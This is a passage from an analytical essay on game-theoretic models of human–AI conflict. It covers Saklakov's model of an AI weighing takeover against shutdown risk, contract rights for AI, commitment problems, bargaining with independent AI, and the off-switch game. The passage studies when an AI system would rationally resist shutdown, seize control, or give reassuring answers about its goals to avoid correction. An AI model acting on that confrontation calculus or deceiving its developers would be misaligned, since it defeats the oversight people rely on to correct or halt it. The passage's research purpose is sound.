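| 2000 | q above 0.6 | Assurance game from 0.5 to 0.6 | q below 0.5 |
| 3000 | q above 0.67 | Chicken from 0.6 to 0.67 | q below 0.6 |
| 5000 | q above 0.8 | Chicken from 0.6 to 0.8 | q below 0.6 |

When v = 3000 and q = 0.63, a lone attack is worth 3150, more than the 3000 from peace. Restraint against an attacker is worth 1110, more than the 1000 from war. The game is therefore chicken. If q falls to 0.5, a lone attack is worth only 2500, and restraint is best whatever the other side does. Mutual restraint is then the only equilibrium, and neither side needs to trust the other.

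Chicken can also arise if war is worse than defeat. Suppose that a lone attack always succeeds, that the loser survives in a reduced state worth 500, and that mutual attack leaves each side with 200. The reduced state might mean that humans lose control of their future but stay alive, or that a company retrains an AI system without deleting it. In the mixed equilibrium, each side still attacks with probability 0.87, so all-out war occurs about three quarters of the time.

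The two sides can have different values of q. If the AI system's attack would succeed with probability 0.8 and the humans' with probability 0.4, and victims always get 0, attack is dominant only for the AI system. Mutual attack is still the only equilibrium if humans know this.

### Saklakov's model of an AI system that looks ahead

The numbers so far have been illustrative. Saklakov (2026), in *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question*, tries to derive the AI system's payoffs from how long it expects to keep running. The system earns a reward r in each time step it operates. It multiplies the value of a reward by a discount factor β, between 0 and 1, for each step of delay, so a system with β close to 1 cares a good deal about the distant future. If it complies with human control, humans will permanently shut it down with probability p in each step.

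The chance that a compliant system is still running after t steps is (1 − p)ᵗ. Adding up its discounted rewards gives

value of compliance = r / (1 − β(1 − p)).

Alternatively, the system can confront humans at once. It then pays a one-time cost C, earns nothing in the first step, and runs forever after without any risk of shutdown. Saklakov assumes that a takeover always succeeds. Its value is

value of confrontation = βr / (1 − β) − C.

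With β = 0.99 and a shutdown risk of 1 percent per step, compliance is worth 50.25r and confrontation is worth 99r − C. Confrontation is better as long as C is less than 48.75r, or nearly 49 steps of normal reward. For a less patient system, with β = 0.9 and a 10 percent shutdown risk, C would have to be less than about 3.7r. With β = 0.5, confrontation is worse even if C is zero and the shutdown risk is 50 percent per step, because the system gives so little weight to the future rewards it would secure.

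Saklakov then turns this into a game. Humans can trust the AI system, which means not intervening, or pre-empt it by trying to shut it down. Here are the payoffs, again with the AI system's first:

| | Humans trust | Humans pre-empt |
|---|---|---|
| **AI complies** | High, high | 0, moderate |
| **AI confronts** | 99r − C, very low | Low, low |

Saklakov's main theorem is that no stable peaceful equilibrium exists if confrontation is worth at least as much to the AI system as compliance. The argument is that a trusted AI system would confront humans, humans can foresee this and will pre-empt it, and an AI system that foresees pre-emption will fight. The conclusion follows if compliance is worth 50.25r and the losses from confrontation are less than 48.75r.

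But 50.25r is the wrong value for the cell in which humans trust and the AI system complies. It includes a 1 percent risk of shutdown in every step, while trusting the system means not shutting it down. Saklakov treats this risk, p, as fixed for simplicity, but acknowledges that it could instead come from a human policy. When p is zero, the paper's formula gives r / (1 − β), or 100r, for compliance, while confrontation brings at most 99r. For any β, complying with humans who never shut the system down is worth r + C more than confronting them.

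Trust and compliance are therefore best responses to each other, and a peaceful equilibrium exists for every value of β, as long as the cost of confrontation is not negative. Saklakov notes that an AI system would have more reason to confront humans if it expected an attack, but keeps this incentive fixed in the game. If fighting back is better for the AI system than submitting to shutdown, mutual conflict is also an equilibrium. The game is then an assurance game, which is how Saklakov introduces it before stating the theorem.

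This peace would be fragile. With β = 0.99 and no penalty for takeover, the system does better by complying only if the risk of shutdown is below 1 in 9801 per step. If a step is a day, that allows about one shutdown every 27 years. A takeover penalty of 10r raises the limit to 1 in 801. A more patient system, with β = 0.999 and no takeover penalty, has a limit of about one in a million. Humans would have to promise almost unconditionally not to shut the system down, and the system would have to believe them.

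Saklakov's conclusion can still hold if some risk of shutdown is outside the control of whoever decides to trust the AI system. For example, a company might go bankrupt, or a new government might ban the system. Then a 1 percent risk of shutdown could be realistic even under trust. Salib and Goldstein give a different reason for pessimism. In their state of nature, humans gain by shutting down even a peaceful AI system because they can put its resources to better use, whereas in Saklakov's game they prefer to keep a compliant system running. If Salib and Goldstein are right about the human payoffs, humans would break the peace whatever the AI system preferred.

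The assumption that takeovers always succeed also matters. If a failed takeover leaves the system with nothing, then even with the 1 percent shutdown risk and no other cost, confrontation pays only if it succeeds more than about 51 percent of the time. Saklakov represents an aligned system as one for which C is enormous, and shows that it never confronts humans. That result follows directly from the assumption and does not tell us how to build such a system. (A later section discusses the off-switch game, in which uncertainty about human preferences can give an AI system a reason to accept shutdown.)

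### How much the choice of matrix decides

DeCanio (2018), in *Games between humans and AIs*, analysed several games in which humans decide whether to run or shut down a powerful AI system and the system is either benign or hostile. This work predates Salib and Goldstein's model, which they describe as, to the best of their knowledge, the first formal game-theoretic model of competition between humans and artificial general intelligence. DeCanio used only the order in which each side ranks the four outcomes. If humans are strongly averse to risk, they shut down the research program. Other rankings lead to several equilibria, or to one that both sides would exchange for a different outcome if the AI system could be guaranteed to be benign. DeCanio also stressed that nobody can know a superintelligent system's preferences in advance.

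Each player can rank the four outcomes in 24 ways without ties. If we ignore differences in labelling, this gives 144 distinct games, including the prisoner's dilemma.

Critics in online debates about AI risk have made this a general objection. They say that people represent a situation as a game, find a terrible equilibrium, and treat it as a mathematical fact about the situation, when it may result from how they wrote the matrix. They often cite John von Neumann, a founder of game theory, who favoured a preventive attack on the Soviet Union. The United States did not attack, and once both countries had nuclear forces that could survive a first strike, neither could gain by attacking first. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* similarly argues that pausing can become the only equilibrium for competing developers if a losing developer's misaligned AI could also cause disaster.

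Salib and Goldstein accept that the state of nature could be an assurance game or chicken, but give two reasons for using the prisoner's dilemma. First, it is a widely used model of conflict without a common authority, including conflict between humans. Second, they argue that it is the hardest type of problem to solve, because attacking is the dominant strategy for both sides, so a solution has to be unusually powerful.

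A conflict can be somewhat worse than a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose the other payoffs stay the same, but peace gives humans 5200 and the AI system only 800, perhaps because humans start with most of the resources. The AI system now prefers mutual attack, which gives it 1000, to peace. In a prisoner's dilemma, both sides would welcome a way to enforce peace, but this AI system would refuse one unless it got better terms.

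Planning for a hard case still makes sense when designing laws. A reform that makes peace worth more to each side than attacking a peaceful opponent creates a peaceful equilibrium in the prisoner's dilemma and in chicken, and does no harm in an assurance game, which already has one. The same caution can backfire for someone deciding whether to attack. If the real game is the assurance game with q = 0.5, humans who mistake it for a prisoner's dilemma will attack, an AI system that foresees this will attack too, and each side will get 1000 when it could have had 3000. Mossakowski and Grass endorse Totschnig's related warning that trying to keep an advanced AI system under control might cause the catastrophe it is meant to prevent.

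## Adding repeated trade, bargaining and shifts in power

The games so far end after one move, so an attacker gives up only one round of peace. When the same parties expect to deal with each other again, the prospect of later gains can make restraint a best response, even in a prisoner's dilemma. For example, a shopkeeper who cheats a regular customer loses that customer's later business.

### How repetition creates new equilibria

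Suppose two players repeatedly play the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs T = 3, R = 2, P = 1 and S = 0. As in Saklakov's model, a discount factor β applies to each round of delay. It can reflect impatience, the chance that the relationship will end before the next round, or both. If a player cares equally about all rounds but each has a 10 percent chance of being the last, β is 0.9.

Let both players follow a simple rule: show restraint until the other attacks, and then attack in every later round. A player who keeps to the rule gets R in every round, which is worth R/(1 − β) in total. One who breaks it gets T once and P from then on, which is worth T + βP/(1 − β). Keeping to the rule is a best response if

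β ≥ (T − R) / (T − P).

With these payoffs, β has to be at least one half.

The folk theorem generalizes this result. Roughly, if players are patient enough, any average payoffs that the game allows can arise in an equilibrium, provided each player gets more than it could secure if the others tried to minimize its payoff. In this game a player can always secure 1 by attacking, so mutual restraint, which gives each player 2, can be sustained in equilibrium. So can an arrangement in which Row attacks every third round and Column doesn't retaliate, since Row then averages 2.33 and Column 1.33. Attacking in every round also remains an equilibrium. Repetition therefore makes peace possible but doesn't guarantee it, and the terms of that peace may be unequal.

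The argument fails if both players know which round is the last. Both will attack in that round whatever happened before, because no later round remains in which to punish them. Since that attack will come anyway, threatening it can't deter an attack in the round before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round.

The threat of retaliation also deters an attack only if the victim can still retaliate afterwards. In the state-of-nature game, the formula would require a β of only one half if both sides could fight back in later rounds, but a deleted AI system cannot punish anyone, and neither can humans who have lost all their power. If an attack ends the relationship, only the loss of future dealings can deter it, and those dealings must be worth more to the attacker than victory.

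### The contract-rights game

Salib and Goldstein want to make future dealings that valuable by giving AI systems the rights to make contracts, hold property and sue for damage. They have in mind ordinary deals, such as an AI system designing a vaccine in exchange for computing time that it could use as it liked. Under current law nobody could enforce such a deal, and the system's owner could confiscate the proceeds. They don't think the two sides could rely on a contract not to attack each other, because after a breach there might be no courts left and nobody left to sue.

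A single deal without contract law is a prisoner's dilemma. Each party gets 3 if both perform and 1 if neither does, while a party that takes the goods and doesn't pay gets 5 and leaves the other with 0. Contract law lets the victim sue, and after damages and legal costs, a one-sided breach leaves each party with 2. Performing is now dominant, because a party that performs gets 3 rather than 2 if the other performs, and 2 rather than 1 if the other breaches.

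Trade gives each side only 3 per round, far less than the 5000 from a lone attack, but the parties can trade many times and can win a decisive war only once. Salib and Goldstein therefore combine the two games. In each round, each side either trades or attacks, and any attack ends the game with the state-of-nature payoffs: 5000 for a lone attacker and 0 for its victim, or 1000 each if both attack. After 1,667 rounds of trade, each side has 5001, more than any attack could bring. They conclude that this overcomes the prisoner's dilemma.

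Their appendix works through a smaller version with three rounds. A lone attack brings the attacker 10, mutual attack brings each side 2, and each round of honest trade adds 4 for each side, so three rounds of trade bring each side 12. Cooperation should break down if the players know which round is last, and Salib and Goldstein note that their main result needs a game with no fixed end. The appendix avoids this problem by treating 10 as the attacker's total payoff for the whole game. A player who has earned 8 in the first two rounds and then attacks ends up with 10 rather than 18, so it prefers to trade once more for a total of 12.

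If the attacker kept its earlier gains, attacking in the last round would bring 18. Both sides would then attack in the last round, and since both would foresee this, they would attack in the first. A war might well destroy some earlier gains, such as data centres, but it would not undo the years of good health a vaccine had already provided. It seems more natural to treat past gains as settled and compare only future payoffs. On that view, peace requires each side to always expect at least 1,667 more rounds, even if they have already traded that many times.

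In another respect, the calculation overstates how much trade is needed to sustain peace. Salib and Goldstein leave the option of ignoring the other side out of the combined game because it is never a best response in the state of nature. Trading partners therefore get only the gains from trade, without the 3000 that each got from peace in the original game. If they keep that 3000 while they trade, trade has to add only 2000, which takes 667 rounds.

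### Discounting

Salib and Goldstein ignore discounting and write in a footnote that including it would, in general, simply mean that more rounds were needed. This is true for extremely patient players. At β = 0.9995, trade overtakes a lone attack after 3,583 rounds. But endless trade is worth only

3 / (1 − β),

which exceeds 5000 only if β is above 0.9994. At β = 0.999 it is worth 3000, and no number of rounds is enough. If the players also keep the 3000 from peace, β has to be above 0.9985.

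Whether 0.9994 is a demanding figure depends on how long a round lasts. If the two sides gain 3 every day, they can discount the future by up to about 20 percent a year and still prefer trade. If they gain 3 every month, the limit is about 0.7 percent a year. The numbers are illustrative, but in any version of the game, players prefer trade only if one round's gains, as a fraction of the prize for attacking, are larger than the fraction of value they lose by waiting a round.

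Even a perfectly patient AI system may have a low β if it doubts that trade will last. If there is a 0.1 percent chance in each round that humans will repeal its rights or replace it, and it would get nothing afterwards, its β is at most 0.999.

Growth can restore the result. If the gains from trade rise by 0.05 percent a round, endless trade at β = 0.999 is worth nearly 6000. Salib and Goldstein expect enormous growth, since trade creates wealth that the parties can use to create more. But growth also makes victory more valuable. If that value rises faster than the gains from trade, a side that prefers trade today may prefer to attack later.

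### Reaching the peaceful equilibrium

However much trade is worth, mutual attack remains an equilibrium of the contract-rights game, because a side that expects an attack gets 1000 by attacking and 0 by trading. The game is therefore an assurance game, as Salib and Goldstein acknowledge. Let V be the value of lasting peace to each side. Trading is the better choice only if a side thinks the other will trade with probability above

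1000 / (V − 4000).

When V is 5001, the point at which Salib and Goldstein declare the dilemma solved, the required confidence is 99.9 percent. It falls quickly as peace becomes more valuable:

| β | Value of trade alone | Confidence needed | Value of trade plus 3000 from peace | Confidence needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.998 | 1500 | Never enough | 4500 | Never enough |
| 0.999 | 3000 | Never enough | 6000 | 50% |
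| 0.9995 | 6000 | 50% | 9000 | 20% |
| 0.9999 | 30,000 | 4% | 33,000 | 3% |

Harsanyi and Selten proposed two criteria for choosing between equilibria. An equilibrium is payoff-dominant if every player prefers it to every other equilibrium. In a symmetric game like this one, an equilibrium is risk-dominant if its strategy is the best choice for a player who thinks the other is equally likely to choose either strategy. Salib and Goldstein argue that both criteria favour cooperation. Cooperation is payoff-dominant if V is above 5000, but risk-dominant only if V is above 6000. In their three-round appendix, they call cooperation uniquely risk-dominant, but the two equilibria there are tied, because trading and not trading are equally good for a player who thinks the other will trade with probability one half.

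Players can also settle on an equilibrium because it stands out. The economist Thomas Schelling called such an equilibrium a focal point. Two people who have to meet in a city but cannot contact each other may both go to the main railway station because each expects the other to think of it.

Salib and Goldstein think law could do something similar for humans and AI systems. Even if legal rights did not change anyone's payoffs, granting them would be evidence that humans understood the value of trade and intended to pursue it. They note that some legal scholars regard this kind of coordination as the main function of law.

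They therefore favour granting the rights before AI systems become dangerous. Humans could force a weak system to work for nothing, so paying it, unlike making an empty gesture, would cost them something. Humans would also be making the first peaceful move, before any AI system could attack.

Salib and Goldstein argue that granting AI systems rights too early would do little harm, because humans would unite to override those rights if the systems did something frightening. But an AI system can make the same prediction, and it has less reason to rely on its rights if humans can easily withdraw them in a crisis. Years of honoured contracts might build some trust, but they would be evidence only of how humans behave when they are not afraid.

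Salib and Goldstein also cite evidence that trade reduces conflict between people. Indian cities with a history of trade between Hindus and Muslims have less religious conflict today. In a randomized experiment, Israelis who received Israeli and Palestinian stocks to trade were more likely to vote for peace. One review found about twice as many studies linking trade to peace as finding the opposite. This evidence is relevant, but it comes from groups of humans, whose abilities do not multiply within a few years.

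### Shifts in power and the commitment problem

Two sides can usually find a deal that both prefer to war. Salib and Goldstein illustrate this with a war that would destroy 20 percent of all resources and that each side has an even chance of winning. Each side can expect 40 percent from fighting, so both would prefer any peaceful split that gives each more than that, which leaves them the 20 percent that war would destroy to bargain over.

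*Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), by the political scientist James Fearon, gives a well-known answer to why wars happen at all. Robert Powell developed part of that answer in *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006). In a commitment problem, both sides would gain from an agreement that one of them will later have reason to break. As Mohseni summarizes Fearon and Powell, a side whose power is growing cannot credibly promise to keep today's terms once it is stronger, so the declining side may prefer to act while it still can.

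Suppose humans and an AI system have 100 units to divide this year and another 100 next year. War would destroy 10 percent of whatever is left to divide, and the winner would take the rest. Humans would win with probability 0.8 this year but only 0.1 next year. A war this year is therefore worth 0.8 × 180 = 144 to humans and 36 to the AI system.

Both sides would do better than war if humans got 150 units and the AI system got 50. But even if humans took all 100 units this year, they would need another 50 next year to reach 150. By then the AI system could expect 0.9 × 90 = 81 from a war, so it would leave humans at most 19. Peace is worth at most 119 to humans, so they attack this year. The AI system would promise them 50 next year, but they have no reason to believe it.

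Simon Goldstein, the philosopher who co-wrote the proposal for AI rights, applies this theory in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* (2026). According to Mohseni, he argues that commitment problems and failures of information, the subject of the next section, are both unusually likely between humans and AI. The speed of AI progress is a clear reason to worry about commitment. States usually gain on their rivals over decades, but an AI system might go from controllable to dominant much faster. In the example, a slower shift would make a deal possible. If the humans' chance of winning fell only from 0.8 to 0.7, the AI system could expect just 27 from a war next year, so it could credibly leave humans up to 73.

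Salib and Goldstein say that the commitment problem undermines a bare right not to be deleted, but that contract rights avoid it because trade creates new value. The example suggests, however, that trade can prevent the war only if the gains are large relative to the shift in power and humans can expect to keep enough of them. Suppose trade adds g units in every year of peace. If humans received all the gains, peace would be worth up to 119 + 2g to them, and they would prefer it once g was above 12.5. If the AI system used its stronger position next year to push humans down to the 9 units they could expect from war, peace would be worth only 109 + g, and g would have to be above 35.

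Trade may also speed up the shift in power. An AI system with property rights could buy computing power or weapons, and Salib and Goldstein accept that a moderate-power system might become strong enough that it no longer needs peace. They argue that granting rights still cannot make conflict more likely, because in their model conflict is practically certain without rights. This holds only if the state of nature is a prisoner's dilemma. If it is an assurance game, humans and AI systems might have kept the peace without rights, and rights that made AI systems much stronger could end that peace.

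Their remedy is to attach duties to the rights. The law could forbid AI systems to improve themselves without human oversight or to buy weapons, and could require them to report how they use computing power. Humans could also reduce what AI systems would expect to gain from victory, for instance with an off switch that worked only some of the time, or with a system that would cripple the production of advanced chips after an AI takeover. The duties depend on the rights in one way, because a fine can only deter an AI system that has something to lose.

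### What humans get from a peaceful bargain

Salib and Goldstein ask when an AI system would rather trade with humans than destroy them. Mohseni asks whether a peaceful deal would leave humans better off than they were before AI. The answers can differ because a side in a negotiation only has to be offered more than it would get if the talks failed. For humans, that fallback, called the disagreement point, may be far worse than life before AI.

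In Mohseni's model, humans and an AI system divide one unit of resources. The example below uses these values:

| Symbol | Meaning | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| x | Share of resources that humans get | What the two sides bargain over |
| s | Productivity of resources in human hands (1 before AI) | 4 |
| x_h | Share that leaves humans exactly as well off as before AI | 0.25 |
| x̄ | Share needed to keep human labour, institutions and infrastructure going | 0.1 |
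| κ | Capability: the AI system's output per unit of resources | Any |
| θ | Independence: the fraction of its productivity that the AI system keeps without humans | Varies |
| δ | Fraction of their pre-AI payoff that humans lose if bargaining fails | 0.5 |

Humans get a payoff of 1 − e^(−sx) from a share x, where s is productivity. Before AI, humans had everything (x = 1) and s was 1, so their payoff was 1 − e^(−1), or about 0.63. With AI, they get the same payoff when sx = 1, so if productivity is 4, the share that leaves them as well off as before is x_h = 1/4.

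An AI system that does not care about humans looks only at its own output. If it leaves humans a share x of at least x̄, it produces κ(1 − x). Without humans it would have all the resources but only part of its productivity, and would produce κθ. It gains from the deal only if x is below 1 − θ, while humans gain relative to the time before AI only if x is above x_h. A deal that leaves both sides better off than they would be without each other therefore exists only if

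θ < 1 − max(x̄, x_h).

In the example, the limit is 1 − 0.25 = 0.75. Capability drops out of the condition because it multiplies the AI system's output with and without humans equally. A highly capable system that depends on human technicians may therefore have to pay them better than a much less capable system that can run its own power plants.

Beyond the limit there can still be a peaceful deal. With δ = 0.5, humans will accept anything that gives them more than half of their old payoff:

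| Independence (θ) | Human shares that both sides accept | Human payoff compared with before AI |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.1 to 0.5 | 52% to 137% |
| 0.75 | 0.1 to 0.25 | 52% to 100% |
| 0.8 | 0.1 to 0.2 | 52% to 87% |
| 0.85 | 0.1 to 0.15 | 52% to 71% |

Suppose θ = 0.8 and the two sides agree on a human share of 0.1. Humans get 52 percent of their old payoff, compared with 50 percent if they walked away. The AI system produces 0.9κ, compared with 0.8κ on its own. Neither side gains by breaking off the agreement, so it is peaceful and stable, but humans would have been better off if nobody had built the system.

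The first row shows that dependence alone does not protect humans either. At θ = 0.5 they could get 137 percent of their old payoff, but the outcome depends on how the two sides divide the gains. Mohseni uses a version of the Nash bargaining solution that gives more of the gains to the side with more bargaining power. As nearly all of that power passes to the AI system, the human share falls to 0.1, which is just enough to keep people working. A mutually beneficial deal was possible in 62 percent of the 16,384 parameter combinations Mohseni tested, but bargaining produced one in only 37 percent when the AI system did not care about humans at all. These figures depend on the ranges tested and are not probabilities.

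Humans have a further source of leverage if they can damage the AI system when talks fail. Let γ be the output they could destroy, as a fraction of the most the system could produce. At θ = 0.8, a deal that restored the humans' old payoff would be possible if γ were above 0.05. For a completely independent system, γ would have to be above 0.25. An off switch that sometimes works could provide this kind of leverage. But if the system's capability grows tenfold and the damage humans can do stays the same, γ falls to a tenth of its former value. The AI system would also be giving humans output to avoid damage, so it would do better if humans did not exist.

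The model assumes that humans have something to lose from a breakdown. Mohseni accepts that if an AI system could get everything it wanted without taking anything from humans, δ would be zero and humans would keep their old standard of living. But δ could be positive even without a war, because an AI system could make humans poorer just by outbidding them for land and energy.

### The comparative-advantage reply

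Salib and Goldstein expect human labour to stay valuable for longer than many people think, even if AI systems become better at every task. They rely on comparative advantage, the principle that each party should do the work for which it gives up the least. Their example is a lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour and could do her own taxes in half an hour. An accountant needs an hour and charges $300. Although the lawyer is faster, she hires the accountant, because doing her own taxes would cost her $500 in lost fees.

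An AI system could be in the lawyer's position. Salib and Goldstein imagine one whose only goal is to find prime numbers. It could maintain its own servers better than humans can, but steering repair robots would take computing time away from finding primes. That time becomes more valuable as the system gets better at finding primes, so greater capability may even increase the gains from hiring people.

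The argument depends on which resource the AI system is short of. If it is short of chips, humans are attractive workers because they don't need chips to live. If it is short of energy, humans compete with it for that energy, and Salib and Goldstein concede that it would have a strong incentive to take over power production and let humans starve. Noah Smith, the economics writer whose argument they build on, makes a similar exception for a world where energy can be turned into more computing. Salib and Goldstein reply that a very capable system might end the energy shortage by building fusion reactors.

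Mohseni grants that humans may keep a comparative advantage but denies that this is enough. Comparative advantage means that humans add something to the AI system's output, so θ is below 1. For humans to be better off than before AI, what they add must be worth more than the share they need, so 1 − θ must be above x_h. If human work adds 10 percent to the system's output and humans need 25 percent of all resources, no wage suits both sides. In the tax example, the lawyer will pay at most $500, so the accountant's comparative advantage does not help her if she cannot live on that. If many accountants compete for the job, the price will fall toward the least that any of them will accept.

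Textbook accounts of comparative advantage usually compare trade with no trade and assume that both parties keep what they own, so the lawyer cannot take the accountant's house. A powerful AI system might be able to take the resources humans live on, or outbid humans for them. We could then no longer conclude from the theorem that both sides gain from trade that humans are better off than they used to be. Mohseni mentions the horses and mules of the United States, most of which disappeared once tractors and motor vehicles could do their work.

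If the economy grows enough, supporting humans might take so small a share of it that this doesn't matter. If s rises from 4 to 100, x_h falls from 0.25 to 0.01. The 0.1 needed to keep human society running then becomes the binding requirement, and the limit on θ rises from 0.75 to 0.9. If x̄ also fell to 0.01, trade could benefit both sides until the AI system was 99 percent independent. Mohseni replies that technology can reduce people's need for land, food and energy only up to a point, and that a fully independent system that doesn't care about humans loses something on every unit it leaves them, however few they need.

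The disagreement is thus largely about how independent AI systems will become and how little humans will need, and neither model can settle either question. Mohseni acknowledges that independence might not grow with capability if the economy keeps producing new tasks for people. Contract and property rights don't remove the problem, because the gains from trade that are supposed to sustain them shrink as θ approaches 1. Mohseni argues that enforcing laws against the AI system to protect humans would then require either another AI system that cared about humans or a constraint built into the first one.

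### How much an independent AI system would have to care

Suppose now that the AI system gives weight α to the human payoff and 1 − α to its own output. If α is 0 it is indifferent to humans, and if α is 1 it cares only about them. When the system no longer needs humans at all (θ = 1), Mohseni shows that they can be better off than before AI, in a deal that also benefits the system, only if α is above

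κx_h / (κx_h + b_H),

where b_H is the human payoff before AI. With x_h = 0.25 and b_H = 0.63, α has to be above 0.28 when κ is 1, 0.80 when it is 10, and 0.975 when it is 100. The more the system could produce with the resources it leaves to humans, the more it has to care in order to leave them.

The conclusion that nearly perfect alignment is necessary depends on what Mohseni calls the premise of insatiable goals. Under this premise, as capability grows, an extra unit of resources becomes ever more valuable to the AI system relative to its value to humans. In the parameter tests, among cases where the AI system was very independent, had strong bargaining power and could do humans great harm, the median α required was 0.98 with the premise and 0.51 without it. An AI system that wanted only a fixed number of proofs, and had no use for resources after that, would need much less care for humans.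 The numbers also depend on the units used for the two payoffs, because a weighted average of human and AI payoffs requires a common scale, which Nash equilibrium does not.

Mohseni also combines alignment with the commitment problem. In a two-period version of the model, humans can halt AI development after the first period and keep the deal they have, or they can let the AI system become more capable and bargain with it again from a weaker position. They halt if they expect the second deal to be worse for them, even when some division of the larger output would have been better for both sides.

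In one computed example, Mohseni had capability rise from 2 to 100 between the periods and varied the AI system's later independence and bargaining power over a grid of cases. Humans halted wastefully in 65 percent of the cases with α = 0 and in 86 percent with α = 0.8. The share rose because a moderately caring system had already given humans an excellent deal in the first period, so they had more to lose by continuing. The wasteful halts disappeared completely only when α exceeded about 0.995.

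A binding promise about the second period would also prevent them, whatever the value of α. But the promise has to bind an AI system that may later be able to outwit whoever enforces it. The terms are also open to bargaining, and humans will get better terms while they can still credibly threaten to halt. Mohseni therefore recommends building such commitment devices before the AI system becomes independent.

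## Checking what each side must know about the other

Most of the games so far assume that humans and the AI system know each other's payoffs and can predict each other fairly well. When these assumptions fail, rational players can reach an outcome that is not an equilibrium. In the assurance game from the first section, restraint is the better choice only if a player thinks the other will show restraint with probability above one half. Suppose Row puts that probability at 0.2 and attacks, while Column puts it at 0.9 and shows restraint. Both know all the payoffs, and each has chosen well given its beliefs. But the result is not an equilibrium, because Column gets 0 and could have had 1 by attacking.

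### What two players have to know

In *Epistemic Conditions for Nash Equilibrium*, Aumann and Brandenburger (1995) worked out what knowledge would rule out such mismatches. In their terms, a player is rational if it maximizes its expected payoff given its beliefs, and it knows something if it assigns that thing probability 1. Something is mutual knowledge if every player knows it, and common knowledge if, in addition, every player knows that every player knows it, and so on without end. A player's conjecture is the set of probabilities it assigns to the other players' actions.

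If each player is rational, knows its own payoffs and knows what the others will do, then each plays a best response to the others, so their choices form a Nash equilibrium by definition. No player needs to know anything about the others' payoffs or whether they are rational.

Players rarely know for certain what the others will do. For two players who have only conjectures, Aumann and Brandenburger's conditions are:

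1. Both know both players' payoffs.
2. Both know that both are rational.
3. Each knows the other's conjecture.

The two conjectures, read as mixed strategies, then form a Nash equilibrium. To see why, suppose Column thinks Row might attack. Column knows Row's payoffs, what Row expects Column to do, and that Row is rational. So attacking must be a best response to what Row expects. The same holds for every action that either player thinks the other might take, which is what a mixed equilibrium requires. This argument doesn't need common knowledge, although many game theorists, including Aumann and Brandenburger themselves, had earlier written as if it were essential.

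The conditions are sufficient but not necessary, since players can also reach an equilibrium by accident. They guarantee only that the players' beliefs about each other's actions form an equilibrium, not that the actions themselves do. In the mixed equilibrium of chicken, for example, all three conditions can hold and both players may still attack.

### Whether humans and an AI system could meet the conditions

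The AI system can meet the condition on payoffs much more easily than humans can. A system trained on a large part of what people have written probably knows, at least roughly, how they rank survival, wealth and freedom. Humans cannot determine an AI system's payoffs from its training. A misaligned system that expects its developer to correct it also has a reason to give reassuring answers when asked about its goals.

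Neither side can easily justify being certain that the other is rational. An AI system would have seen plenty of evidence that people make mistakes. Humans would have to be sure that the system acts on its preferences, but in the experiment by Zhou and Ackerman described earlier, language models with fairly consistent preferences did not work harder for the prizes they ranked highly. Aumann and Brandenburger point out that even if both sides are rational, the result fails unless each knows that the other is.

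Hila (2026), in *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma*, objects more generally that classical game theory implicitly gives every player the same psychology of beliefs and desires, and argues that this assumption cannot be extended to humans and AI. The objection goes too far as a reason not to give AI systems payoffs, since payoffs need only summarize behaviour. It is stronger against the conditions in this section, because they concern what each player believes about the other's beliefs.

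One side can sometimes know the other's conjecture, as an everyday example from Aumann and Brandenburger shows. A woman buying a car may know what statistics the salesman has about how customers bargain, and so know what he expects of her. A developer who publishes a policy on when it will shut systems down likewise has a fair idea of what a system that has read the policy will expect. But the salesman's statistics come from many earlier sales, while a first takeover attempt has no precedents, and a published policy is useful only if the system believes it.

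### Three or more players

With three or more players, the players still need only mutual knowledge of payoffs and rationality, but their conjectures must be common knowledge. They must also have a common prior, meaning that their beliefs differ only because they have different information.

Aumann and Brandenburger illustrate the need for a common prior with a game in which Rowena and Colin play matching pennies. A third player, Matt, chooses between a sure payoff of 2 and a bet that pays 3 if the coins match and nothing if they differ. In the only Nash equilibrium, the coins match half the time, so the bet is worth 1.5 and Matt takes the sure 2. But if Matt thinks the coins will match three quarters of the time, the bet is worth 2.25 and he takes it. He can think this while agreeing with the others that each coin is equally likely to show either side. The players are then not in equilibrium,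 even though they can all be rational and their beliefs can be common knowledge.

People who deal with several copies of an AI system are in Matt's position, because they have to judge whether the copies' choices are correlated. A common prior is doubtful here, because human expectations come from evolution and experience, while an AI system's come from training. Even human experts on AI risk, who have read one another's arguments for years, still disagree widely about what such systems will do.

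### Games with private types

In 1967 and 1968, John Harsanyi published a method for analysing games in which players do not know each other's payoffs. Each player has a type, which determines its payoffs and which only that player knows. The model treats the types as drawn at random, with probabilities that all players know. A strategy specifies what each type of a player would do. In equilibrium, usually called a Bayesian Nash equilibrium, every type plays a best response, given those probabilities.

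Suppose humans have the payoffs of the assurance game, and the AI system is one of two types. A conditional type also has those payoffs, while an aggressive type has the payoffs of the prisoner's dilemma and attacks regardless of what humans do. Let m be the probability that the system is aggressive, and suppose the conditional type restrains itself. Humans then get 3(1 − m) on average if they restrain themselves and 2(1 − m) + m if they attack, so restraint is better for them only if m is below one half.

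If m is 0.6, humans attack, and the conditional type's best response is to attack too. War then always occurs, even in the 40 percent of cases where both sides would have kept the peace if humans had known the system's type. If m is below one half, peace with the conditional type is an equilibrium, but so is war with both types.

Harsanyi's method is an improvement because players don't need to know the other side's actual payoffs, only the probability of each set of payoffs it might have. The players must still agree on those probabilities, and the actual payoffs must be among the possibilities they consider.

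### The off-switch game

In the best-known game of this kind about AI, the human has the private type. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) analyzes when an AI system would let a human switch it off. The system is considering an action, and only the human knows U, the action's value to the human. The system can act at once, which bypasses the human's control, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for the human to decide. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) makes the link with Harsanyi explicit by adding a first move in which nature chooses U.

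| | Human switches it off | Human lets it act |
|---|---|---|
| **AI waits** | 0 | U |
| **AI acts at once** | U | U |
| **AI switches itself off** | 0 | 0 |

Each cell has one number because both players get the same payoff. Suppose the AI system thinks U is +10 with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. Acting at once is worth 6 − 4 = 2 on average, and switching itself off is worth 0. If it waits, and the human reliably vetoes the action when U is −10 and allows it when U is +10, it gets 0 in the first case and +10 in the second, which is worth 6 on average. So the system does best by waiting and letting the human decide whether to switch it off.

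Now suppose the human makes the wrong choice with probability e, whether the action is good or bad. Waiting is then worth

0.6 × 10(1 − e) − 0.4 × 10e = 6 − 10e,

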